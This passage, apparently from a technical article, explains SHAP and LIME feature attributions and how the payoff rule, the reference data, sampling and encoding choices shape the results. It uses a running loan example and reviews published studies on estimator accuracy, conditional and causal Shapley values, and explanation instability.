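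*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains that Shapley values depend only on the differences between the payoffs of coalitions and their complements, which paired sampling measures directly. The loan example has two such differences: 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35 between both features and neither, and 0.65 − 0.55 = 0.10 between income alone and credit history alone. Income's Shapley value is (0.35 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.225, and credit history's is (0.35 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.125.

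The paper's own method, OddSHAP, uses a quick tree model to find the interactions that affect these differences most, then includes them in the regression. The table shows OddSHAP's mean squared error on three tabular datasets, with about 75 coalitions per feature for Cancer and NHANES and about 110 for Crime. Permutation sampling, an older method, adds features in random orders.

| Dataset | Features | Permutation sampling | Leverage SHAP | OddSHAP |
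|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 30 | 0.00011 | 0.000032 | 0.0000042 |
| NHANES (health survey) | 79 | 0.0035 | 0.00062 | 0.000058 |
| Crime | 101 | 2.7 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

The models' outputs are on different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. OddSHAP's advantage depends on having enough samples. With fewer than ten coalitions per feature, it just returns the Shapley values of the quick tree model. An existing method called RegressionMSR was slightly more accurate than OddSHAP on a small text model and a small image model.

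All these methods estimate the Shapley values of whatever payoffs the analyst has chosen. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that Kernel SHAP's correctness depends on that choice, and that its usual version relies on assumptions about feature independence. More samples bring the estimate closer to the Shapley values of the chosen payoffs, but they can't correct a poor choice of payoffs.

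### Why the attributions always add up

SHAP attributions add up to the total because the method requires it. This property, called local accuracy, is therefore not evidence that an explanation is right, although people sometimes treat it that way, partly because of its name. With two features and a total of 0.35, the analyst could satisfy local accuracy by picking any number for income and giving the remainder to credit history, for example 1.35 and −1.00.

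Kernel SHAP's estimates can be wrong and still sum to the correct total. Suppose it samples only one coalition for the loan applicant, the one that contains income alone. The regression then gives income 0.20 and credit history 0.15. Both figures are wrong, but they sum to exactly 0.35 because the regression is constrained to match that total, however small the sample is.

Feature attributions can be calculated exactly and sum to the correct total but still explain a prediction poorly. The Saabas method, an older method for trees, follows a case down the tree and credits each change in the expected output to the feature at that split. In effect, it uses one order of features, whereas SHAP averages over all orders. If the loan tree splits on income first, the applicant's income gets 0.20 and her credit history gets 0.15. If it splits on credit history first, income gets 0.25 and credit history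 gets 0.10. Both explanations sum to 0.35, but they differ even though the two trees give every applicant the same score. Lundberg and colleagues show that the Saabas method also violates consistency, because changing a model to rely more on a feature can lower that feature's attribution.

The sum is still useful for catching numerical errors, although a correct sum doesn't show that the prediction was divided correctly among the features. *QuadraSHAP* (2026), which presents another fast algorithm, uses the sum to test software for explaining trees, and counts a discrepancy above 0.0001 as a failure. Wettenstein and colleagues used a similar check and found that TreeSHAP became unstable on trees more than 32 levels deep, because its rounding errors built up.

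Even exact Shapley values can mislead someone who expects them to predict the effect of a change. Lundberg and Lee asked people to explain a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with either fever or cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods tested. Relative to a patient with no symptoms, SHAP gives each symptom +1, the average of the 5 points it adds when counted first and the 3 it subtracts when counted second. The attributions sum to the patient's score of 2, but curing the cough would raise that score to 5.

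## What replaces a feature that is left out, and why does it matter?

SHAP software replaces absent features with values from background data, and there are two main rules for choosing those values. The interventional rule draws them from the whole background, regardless of the applicant's known features, while the conditional rule draws them only from background cases that share those features.

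Suppose the software keeps an applicant's age, 22, and leaves out the length of her credit history. Under the interventional rule, it replaces the missing length with values from everyone, including the 30-year histories of people in their fifties, while under the conditional rule it uses only values from other 22-year-olds.

For a case $x$, let $x_S$ be the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ the absent features, drawn at random. The payoffs are

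$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Many papers call the interventional rule "marginal" and the conditional rule "observational". The two rules give the same results when the features are independent, as income and credit history are in the loan model. When features depend on each other, the choice of rule often matters more than any other choice in the method, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

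The choice of rule is also easy to overlook, and a reader can't safely guess which one produced a SHAP chart. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule, but Kernel SHAP uses the interventional rule as an approximation. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP also use the interventional rule by default. Yet *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional rule as the standard one.

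### Adding sex to the loan example

The bank's formula does not include sex, but an auditor can still list sex as a third feature and ask for its attribution. A woman with a high income and a long credit history scores 0.80, which is 0.35 above the baseline.

| What is known about her | Interventional payoff | Conditional payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Income | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| History | 0.55 | 0.55 |
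| Sex | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Income and history | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Income and sex | 0.65 | 0.575 |
| History and sex | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| All three | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The payoffs differ only where her sex is known and her credit history is not. In those rows, the conditional rule draws histories from women, 25% of whom have a long one, rather than from all applicants, 50% of whom do. Once her history is known, her sex adds no information about her score.

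With three features, Shapley's formula gives a weight of 1/3 to adding a feature first, 1/3 to adding it last, and 1/6 to adding it after each of the other two. Under the conditional rule, the attribution for sex is therefore

$$\tfrac13(0.40-0.45) + \tfrac16(0.575-0.65) + \tfrac16(0.55-0.55) + \tfrac13(0.80-0.80) \approx -0.029$$

The same calculation gives the other attributions, and those of a man with the same income and history:

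| Rule and applicant | Income | History | Sex | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional, woman or man | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Conditional, woman | 0.221 | 0.158 | −0.029 | 0.35 |
| Conditional, man | 0.229 | 0.092 | +0.029 | 0.35 |

The model treats these two people identically, but the conditional rule attributes 0.158 to her long history and 0.092 to his. Long histories are rarer among women, so hers raises the expected score more once her sex is known. Someone comparing the two explanations might wrongly conclude that the bank rewards women more for a long history.

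The interventional value of zero describes the formula correctly. But it is zero for every applicant, so it doesn't show that women score 0.10 less than men on average.

### What each rule costs

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an example in which the conditional rule credits a feature the model doesn't use. Two features are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model outputs the first feature and ignores the second. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above the baseline. The interventional rule gives all 0.5 to the first feature, while the conditional rule gives each feature 0.25.

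A small change to the example shows what the interventional rule costs. Suppose a model outputs 1 when both features are 1 and 0 when both are 0. The interventional rule also needs its outputs for the mixed inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data. If those outputs are $a$ and $b$, the attributions when both features are 1 are

$$\phi_1 = \frac{1+a-b}{4}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{1-a+b}{4}$$

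With $a=1$ and $b=0$, the first feature gets 0.5 and the second gets 0. With $a=0$ and $b=1$, these values are swapped. The two models agree on every case that can occur, so no test on real cases could tell them apart. The conditional rule gives 0.25 to each feature in both models.

A model's behaviour on impossible inputs is mostly an accident of training. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that a model can match the true function on realistic data and still get very different attributions, purely because it behaves differently on other inputs. Someone could exploit this to hide a bias. Two of the paper's authors, Blöbaum and Minorics, had defended the interventional rule in 2019, and their revised version restricts the rule to realistic inputs. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) argues against using unrealistic inputs at all.

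The conditional rule can also conceal bias, because the credit it gives to features the model doesn't use is taken from the features it does use. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) imagine a moving company whose model uses only sex, recommending every man and no woman. Of the applicants, 50% are men who are good at lifting, 40% are men who are not, and 10% are women who are not. For a man who lifts well, the interventional rule gives 0.10 to his sex and nothing to his lifting. The conditional rule halves the credit for his sex to 0.05 and gives the other 0.05 to his lifting, because every good lifter in the data is a man.

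A more practical problem is finding cases that share the known features. If no one else in the data has an applicant's exact income, she is the only match. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that if all her values are unique, every feature gets an equal share of the credit, whatever the model does. They trained a linear model on 442 diabetes patients that used only three of the ten features, but the conditional rule also gave credit to the other seven. Adding a little noise to the data would have made all ten attributions identical.

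Software for the conditional rule therefore has to estimate what values the left-out features take among similar people. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, developed several ways of doing this, including fitting a normal distribution and giving more weight to background cases that resemble the applicant. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* tries large models pretrained for tabular data. The analyst has to choose among these methods, each of which introduces its own errors. The interventional rule needs only the background data.

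### The dispute over which rule is right

Janzing and colleagues distinguish between a fact about a person and the number entered into the model. Age and credit history are correlated in the world, but anyone can enter any pair of values into a computer. The model's output depends only on the values entered, regardless of any causal link between them. To find out what an input does, they argue, one should set it directly and leave the others unchanged, as the interventional rule does. On this view, Lundberg and Lee chose the wrong definition of SHAP but approximated it with the right one, so researchers who bring the approximation closer to the original definition make SHAP worse.

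Aas and colleagues argue that if the payoff is meant to represent what we can infer about the model's output from the known features, the best guess is the conditional expectation, because it has the smallest expected squared error. They say that features in real data are rarely independent, and warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model.

Both teams ran experiments that favoured their own rule, but these can't settle which rule is better, because each team measured error against values that its own rule produces. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took the correct value to be each coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which for a linear model is exactly the interventional Shapley value. Aas and colleagues measured error against "true" Shapley values, which they defined with the conditional rule.

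Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between the interventional and conditional rules depends on the purpose. They support the interventional rule with a model of loan defaults trained on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value under each rule and reset up to ten of them to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was guaranteed, because resetting a feature in their model changes the log-odds by exactly its interventional value. Real applicants also can't always change one feature alone, since paying off a debt may alter several. Still, the conditional rule may lead an applicant to change a feature that the model ignores, which would not lower her predicted risk.

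They support the conditional rule with a search for genes that affect how leukaemia responds to a drug. They took real data on 1,000 genes, simulated a response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. This is better evidence than the loan test because the correct genes did not depend on either rule. But the interventional ranking also improved when they switched to a model that spreads its weight over correlated genes, so its weaker result was partly due to the lasso.

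Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional values could help detect bias because they can reveal that a model depends indirectly on a feature its developers left out. They trained a model to predict deaths among 25,535 people without using body mass index, and the conditional rule still gave body mass index credit. In the loan example, the conditional value of −0.029 for sex is the same kind of signal. However, comparing the average scores of women and men provides this signal more directly, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler tools such as correlation analysis exist. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that a fairness auditor may take a non-zero value as proof that the model uses a forbidden feature.

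Shapley's axioms do not resolve the dispute, although people often cite them as a reason to trust SHAP. Sundararajan and Najmi explain that the axioms apply to the payoffs, not to the model. A feature that never changes the payoff gets zero, but under the conditional rule a feature can change the payoff, and so receive credit, without ever changing the model's output. Each way of defining the payoffs therefore has its own "unique" Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to replace absent features with the values of one chosen reference case, a method they call Baseline Shapley. They prove that it is the only method satisfying a longer list of axioms about the model. Averaging its attributions over random reference cases gives the interventional rule.

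The choice of replacement seems to affect case reviewers' confidence more than their accuracy. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of replacing absent features in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts. None of the eight reliably improved accuracy over showing no explanation. Conditional explanations raised the odds of greater confidence by 58%, while the 11% increase under the interventional rule was not statistically significant. Participants found explanations clearest when the software drew a value for each absent feature separately, which breaks even the links among those features.

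### Causal Shapley values

Neither rule distinguishes between a feature that causes another and one that merely accompanies it. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose a third payoff:

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

The *do* means that someone sets the known features to these values in the world, and the absent features respond as they really would. Janzing and colleagues use the same notation for setting the model's inputs, where changing one input does not affect the others.

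In the loan example, the answer depends on why women have shorter credit histories. Suppose couples tend to take out loans in the husband's name, so that being a woman shortens a person's history. The causal attribution for sex is then −0.029, as under the conditional rule. Suppose instead that sex has no effect on anyone's history, and the gap arose because the bank advertised to younger women and older men. The causal attribution is then zero, as under the interventional rule. The model and the data are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them alone can show which attribution is right.

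Heskes and colleagues also split each attribution into a direct effect, through the model's use of the feature, and an indirect effect, through other features. If sex causes shorter histories, the whole attribution of −0.029 is indirect. This split is more useful to an auditor than the total because it distinguishes a model that uses sex from one that uses something sex affects.

Another variant, asymmetric Shapley values, averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If sex affects credit history, sex must come first, and its attribution doubles to −0.058. This puts more emphasis on the root cause but gives up the symmetry axiom. Heskes and colleagues show that the result can be fragile, using a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent features is 1. Each feature normally gets 0.25, but declaring that one comes before the other, even though neither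 affects the other, changes the attributions to 0 and 0.5.

Researchers are still producing new causal versions. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) reviews several, including some that give credit to the arrows in a causal diagram. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) consider a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Conditional Shapley values count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, because it could also explain a high reading. Their version, which intervenes on the other features, gives breakfast no importance. But a good diagnostic model should account for breakfast, so the negative value is a reasonable description of such a model and is wrong only if read as a claim that breakfast prevents diabetes.

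All these methods require someone to supply the causal diagram. For credit histories, people may disagree about the diagram as much as about the bank's fairness.

### Compared with whom?

Analysts who agree on a rule can still get different attributions if they use different background data. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets Shapley values as explaining why the model gave this output rather than the average. It adds that there may be no real case with that average output. In the loan example, the baseline is 0.45, and no applicant has that score.

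Merrick and Taly prove that interventional SHAP values are averages of comparisons with individual reference cases:

$$\phi(x) = E_{r}\bigl[\phi(x; r)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi(x; r)$ explains the difference between the outputs for $x$ and for one reference case $r$, whose values replace any absent features. They have a second model for the moving company, which recommends only men who are good at lifting. For one of these men, the comparisons work out as follows:

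| Compared with | Share of applicants | Sex | Lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who are not good lifters | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Men who are not good lifters | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Men who are good lifters | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| All applicants (weighted average) | 100% | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The model requires both features equally, but sex gets an attribution of only 0.05 because so few women applied. An auditor who saw that figure might think sex hardly mattered, but when the comparison is only with the women who applied, sex accounts for half the difference in the model's output.

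People who have been refused a loan usually want a comparison with those who were approved. Suppose the bank's threshold is 0.6, and it refuses an applicant who scores 0.5, with a high income and a short history. When she is compared with all applicants, her income gets +0.175 and her history −0.125. These figures correctly explain why she scored 0.05 above average, but she wants to know why she was refused. When she is compared with approved applicants, who all have a high income and a long history, her income gets zero and her history −0.30.

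Merrick and Taly found a similar change in a LendingClub model of default risk. A high-income borrower had a predicted risk of 0.28, which they assumed was high enough to reject him. His credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed about zero when he was compared with all applicants, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when he was compared with accepted applicants. His recently opened accounts were the largest factor in both comparisons, at 0.10 and 0.11.

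*On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes a more tailored option called counterfactual SHAP. Its reference cases are altered versions of the applicant that would have received a different decision. For the refused applicant above, the obvious reference case is herself with a long credit history, so history again accounts for the whole −0.30.

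A badly chosen reference population can make an explanation almost useless. Merrick and Taly explained a low score from a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. With real people as references, capital gains contributed −0.03. When they instead drew each feature's value evenly from its full range, capital gains contributed −0.79, because nearly all the artificial references had large gains, while more than 90% of people in the real data had none.

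Averaging can also hide large effects that point in opposite directions. In Merrick and Taly's model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average attribution of 3 for a prediction of 210 rentals, but it was the largest factor in over 60% of the individual comparisons. They recommend checking the spread of the comparisons, or grouping similar ones, before relying on the average.

The reference population matters even when the features are independent and the interventional and conditional rules agree. Amoukou and Brunel found that SHAP, like LIME, gives misleading explanations of their model with two linear formulas. SHAP can credit features that are absent from the formula applied to the case being explained, because some reference cases fall under the other formula. Using only reference cases that fall under the same formula would remove this credit, but also any credit for the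 feature that decides which formula applies.

Sundararajan and Najmi suggest giving the reference case the same values as the applicant for anything she can't change, such as her age. Those features then get attributions of zero, and the explanation covers only what she could act on. This is sensible for advising an applicant but risky for an audit, because if every reference for a woman is another woman, her sex gets an interventional attribution of zero even in a model that directly subtracts points for being female.

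## Why can one prediction receive several different explanations?

LIME and Kernel SHAP both sample at random, have settings that someone must choose, and use the data in whatever form the bank stores it. A different sample, setting or data format can change which features rank highest, often while the applicant's score barely changes. Retraining the model or switching methods can have the same effect.

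### Random sampling

For the loan applicant with a high income and a long credit history, SHAP gives income an attribution of 0.225 and history 0.125 when the background data is all the bank's applicants. Suppose the software instead uses ten applicants drawn at random, of whom seven have a high income, three have a long history and two have both. Income then gets 0.13 and history 0.19, so history becomes the main reason for her score. With ten background applicants, history gets the larger attribution in about 13% of draws. With 100, this almost never happens, because attributions vary little between samples of that size compared with the gap between income and history.

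Real models often have several features with similar attributions, so 100 background cases may be too few. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept each model fixed and explained each prediction five times, each time drawing 100 new background cases, a number common in SHAP's own tutorials. For a neural network trained on 36,000 borrowers in the Give Me Some Credit dataset, two runs gave different leading features in 42.9% of comparisons. On the German credit data the figure was 4.4%. The network was a transformer for tabular data, and its top three features varied between runs more than those of the other four types of model, so 42.9% is towards the high end. With a heart dataset of 278 features, two runs gave different top threes in about 80% of comparisons.

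Confident predictions can have unstable explanations too. The network gave one German applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. Over five runs, no feature was in the top three more than three times, and the number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. This applicant was unusual, since for the median applicant three features each reached the top three in at least four of the five runs.

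Visani, Bagli and colleagues had noticed the same problem in LIME earlier. In *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020), they proposed running LIME several times on the same case and calculating two indices. The variables stability index is the average share of features that two runs have in common, so two runs that each choose seven features and share five score 5/7. The coefficients stability index measures how often the 95% confidence intervals for a feature's coefficient overlap between runs. This index is rather lenient, because noisier coefficients have wider intervals, which overlap more easily. When the researchers ran LIME ten times on a credit model trained on Italian loans, a poor choice of kernel width and ridge penalty gave the same borrower very different explanations from run to run.

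### Small changes in the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, tested whether nearly identical cases get similar explanations. Their measure is the largest change in the explanation, relative to the change in the input, within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the case:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

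On data with two features, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. Adding slight noise to images of handwritten digits hardly changed the predicted probability, but it sometimes changed LIME's explanation dramatically.

Explanations can also differ because the model's output changes abruptly. If a classifier approves only people who earn at least 50,000, people earning 49,900 and 50,100 get opposite decisions, and their explanations should differ. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) shows that models whose output changes smoothly tend to have more robust explanations. Some of the instability therefore comes from the model, and a better explanation method would not remove it.

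Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, propose a score for business users, the Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES). They add about 3% random noise to a case's numerical features, make 20 such copies, and calculate

$$\text{CIES}(x) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{average over copies of } \sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)-\phi_j(x')|}{\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)|}\right)$$

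The weight $w_j$ is proportional to 1 divided by the feature's rank, so changes in the top-ranked features affect the score most. A score of 1 means the attributions did not change. If noise moved the loan applicant's attributions from 0.225 and 0.125 to 0.205 and 0.135, the score would be 0.91.

They tested four kinds of tree model on customer churn, German credit and staff turnover, with 100 cases for each model and dataset:

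| Model | SHAP: churn | SHAP: credit | SHAP: turnover | LIME: churn | LIME: credit | LIME: turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.954 | 0.973 | 0.936 | 0.829 | 0.791 | 0.745 |
| CatBoost | 0.903 | 0.969 | 0.961 | 0.800 | 0.713 | 0.652 |
| LightGBM | 0.879 | 0.930 | 0.936 | 0.810 | 0.636 | 0.524 |
| XGBoost | 0.848 | 0.894 | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.669 |

The last three models are types of gradient boosting. LIME scored lower than SHAP throughout, but the comparison is not quite fair because the SHAP values came from TreeSHAP, which has no sampling noise. LIME's sampling noise would lower its score somewhat even if the input did not change.

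The training data also mattered. Only 16% of the staff in the turnover data had left, so Văduva and colleagues also trained the models with extra synthetic leavers, a common way to help a model learn about a rare class. LightGBM then found leavers more reliably, but its SHAP score fell from 0.936 to 0.700, and the random forest's fell from 0.936 to 0.772.

The ranking of models was the same under five ways of weighting the features, but the size of the differences depended on the measure. On CIES, random forests averaged 0.927 and CatBoost 0.924. When Văduva and colleagues converted Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's older measure to a scale from 0 to 1, random forests scored 0.839 and CatBoost only 0.307. The older measure is based on the worst case and gives minor features as much weight as major ones. Part of the difference may also be due to units, since SHAP normally explains boosted models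 in log-odds and random forests in probabilities. CIES removes the units by dividing by the size of the original explanation, but the older measure does not.

### Settings and encoding

LIME's kernel width can change an explanation, as it did in the income-threshold example, and Amoukou and Brunel note that the width is hard to choose well, particularly when there are many features. The spread of the perturbations also affects how sharply explanations differ between neighbouring cases. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) shows that, in a version of LIME with continuous perturbations, the explanation can change by at most $\nabla f_{\max}/(2\sigma)$ per unit of change in the input, where $\nabla f_{\max}$ is the model's steepest slope and $\sigma$ is the spread of the perturbations. Halving the spread doubles this limit. A more local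 explanation can therefore be less stable, and the analyst has to decide how much stability to give up for locality.

How the data is encoded is easier to overlook, because whoever chose the encoding probably did so for reasons unrelated to explanations. Lenders, for example, may store exact ages or bands such as 25 to 34. Patel (2026) studied how such bands affect SHAP and LIME in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. Patel trained a random forest on exact ages from the Adult census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, then kept the model fixed and replaced each age with the midpoint of its band. Patel used three, five or ten bands, with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. With three bands of equal width, everyone younger than about 41 was given an age of 29.

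Patel explained predictions for the same 120 people using both exact and banded ages, repeating each explanation with several random seeds. Patel measured the noise by comparing repeated runs on exact ages. The second and third columns below show how far the age attribution typically moved, as a multiple of that noise. The rank correlations compare the order of all 12 features before and after banding.

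| Age bands | SHAP change ÷ noise | LIME change ÷ noise | Predicted class changed | Median rank correlation, SHAP | Median rank correlation, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% | 0.979 | 0.986 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.2 | 1.7% | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% | 0.993 | 0.993 |
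| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The multiple of 59 is so large partly because the noise was tiny, at 0.00036. The age attribution moved by 0.0215, or about two percentage points of predicted probability. That is roughly 5% of the total size of a person's attributions, enough to matter to someone comparing age with another feature of middling importance. The noise also appears to come only from sampling coalitions, with the same 40 background cases used in every run. Drawing new background cases for each run would probably have increased the noise and reduced the multiple.

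The usual checks on a model would not have revealed the change. The forest's area under the ROC curve, a measure of ranking accuracy, fell from 0.9138 to 0.9097 at worst. Depending on the bands, 45% to 94% of people kept the same predicted class while their SHAP attribution for age moved further than it did in 95% of the repeated runs.

These changes may be correct. Patel proves that, for Kernel SHAP, banding the ages gives the same explanation as keeping the original model and replacing the person's age and the background ages with their banded values. If the bank's software treats a 40-year-old as 29, the age attribution should change. The experiment can't separate this legitimate change from any unwanted sensitivity to the encoding.

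LIME's attributions changed by clearly more than its noise only when there were three bands, but this doesn't make it the more reliable method. On a common scale, its noise was about five times SHAP's, which could hide a real change. LIME also fits a straight line across the steps that the bands create. Its intercept can absorb a change in the prediction, while SHAP has to divide that change among the features. Patel could not tell which of these reasons mattered most. The results cover one feature, one dataset and one model, so the multiples are unlikely to carry over to other cases.

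### How a rank correlation can hide the change

A reader who saw only the rank correlations would conclude that banding had almost no effect. With 12 features, Spearman's correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{286}$$

where $d$ is the number of places each feature moves. If two neighbouring features swap places, the correlation is 0.993. If one feature moves past two others, it is 0.979, the lowest median in the table. If the order stays the same, it is exactly 1, even if the leading attribution falls from 0.40 to 0.13 and the next one stays at 0.12.

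The formula also gives every position the same weight. Swapping the first and second features lowers the correlation as much as swapping the eleventh and twelfth, although only the first swap would change what a bank tells an applicant. Patel ranked features by absolute size, which is normal practice, so a feature could switch from helping an applicant to hurting her without affecting the correlation.

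Measures of size can also hide changes in the order of the features. Hwang and colleagues compared the distance between two runs' attributions with the distance predicted by a simple model of random variation. Almost none of the pairs exceeded the predicted distance, even for the transformer whose leading feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons. When several attributions are nearly equal, tiny changes can reorder them. An analyst therefore needs to check the sizes, the signs and the leading features separately.

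### Retraining the model

Two models can be equally accurate but rely on different features, which is called the Rashomon effect or model multiplicity. Hwang and colleagues compared the effect of retraining their models with new random seeds to the effect of drawing new background cases. On the German credit data and a diabetes dataset, each with fewer than 1,000 people, retraining generally changed the explanations more. On two datasets of about 45,000 people, new background cases changed them more. These results fit earlier work reviewed in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026). One team found that SHAP explanations vary with a neural network's starting weights and the order of its training examples, and another found that explanations become more consistent as the training data grows.

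Patel also trained a second forest on ages in five bands. Its accuracy was almost the same as the first forest's (0.9126 against 0.9138), but age's share of the total attribution typically differed between the two by 2.0 percentage points with SHAP and 0.7 with LIME. Both figures are about twice the differences that banding alone produced in the original forest, though this test changed both the model and the encoding.

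Models can also agree overall but differ on details. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) finds that the models within a credit-risk system largely agree about which features matter in general, but disagree most about rare categories. For one such category, loans for starting a venture, the standard deviation of its importance across models was 83% of the mean.

Unlike sampling noise, these differences can reflect how each model works. But an applicant could still receive a different reason for her refusal just because the bank trained its model with another random seed.

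### Switching between methods

For the loan applicant with a high income and a short credit history, LIME gives +0.38 to income and −0.22 to credit history, while SHAP gives +0.175 and −0.125. Most practitioners would not count this as a disagreement. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and all but one said that the values from different methods are not directly comparable. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs. Twenty-two of the 25 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often run into disagreements.

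Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both explanations, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if both match. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a set of features chosen by the user. LIME and SHAP agree perfectly on all six measures for the loan applicant, although LIME's figure for income is more than twice SHAP's.

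They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods that use the model's gradients. They used enough samples for the explanations to stabilize, so sampling noise should account for little of the disagreement. On a model that classifies news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed much more closely on images, where they shared 95% of their top features. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, LIME and SHAP share eight of their ten most important features overall. However, their Kendall rank correlation is only 0.43, which means they put about 71% of feature pairs in the same order. LIME's most important feature, outright home ownership, ranks eleventh in SHAP.

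Krishna and colleagues studied how people choose between conflicting explanations by showing 25 practitioners and researchers pairs of explanations from a model of criminal risk. When participants saw a disagreement between Kernel SHAP and another method, they chose Kernel SHAP about two-thirds of the time. Their reasons included a method's theory or publication date (33%), a match with their own intuition (32%), and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Relying on intuition is risky because one purpose of an explanation is to reveal when a model behaves unexpectedly.

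The paper's summary reports that 86% either used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve disagreements, but this figure covers only the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two suggested measuring fidelity.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to take more samples. Sampling error usually falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many runs of the model. When Hwang and colleagues increased the background from 100 cases to 1,600 for the transformer, the share of comparisons with different top threes fell from 49% to 19%. But this is slow. Even with 100 background cases, explaining 9,000 borrowers a single time took about 24 hours on a graphics processor.

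Sometimes the software can eliminate the noise. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) notes that Kernel SHAP has no sampling uncertainty once it has used every coalition. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that if the features do not interact, a much smaller sample gives exact estimates, as long as the sampled coalitions are varied enough to determine every coefficient. Either way, the choice of background cases can still vary. On the diabetes data, Hwang and colleagues used every coalition and all 313 training cases, and the runs almost never disagreed.

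S-LIME, which Zhou, Hooker and Wang introduced in 2021, runs a statistical test each time it selects a feature and generates more perturbations if a new sample might well lead to a different choice. This makes the list of features more repeatable for a given kernel width. *OptiLIME* (2020) instead searches for the kernel width that gives the most stable explanation while still fitting the model well enough near the case. Someone still has to decide how good a fit is enough.

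BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which Slack and colleagues introduced in 2021, replace the usual regression with a Bayesian one that expresses each attribution's uncertainty as a range of plausible values. They also estimate how many perturbations would narrow that range to a chosen width. For example, if income's attribution is 0.20 with a range of 0.17 to 0.23, and credit history's is 0.18 with a range of 0.14 to 0.22, the bank should not tell the applicant that income was the main reason, because the ranges overlap. Hwang and colleagues note that the original evaluation did not examine disagreement about rankings. They suggest running the whole process several times and reporting how often each feature reaches the top three.

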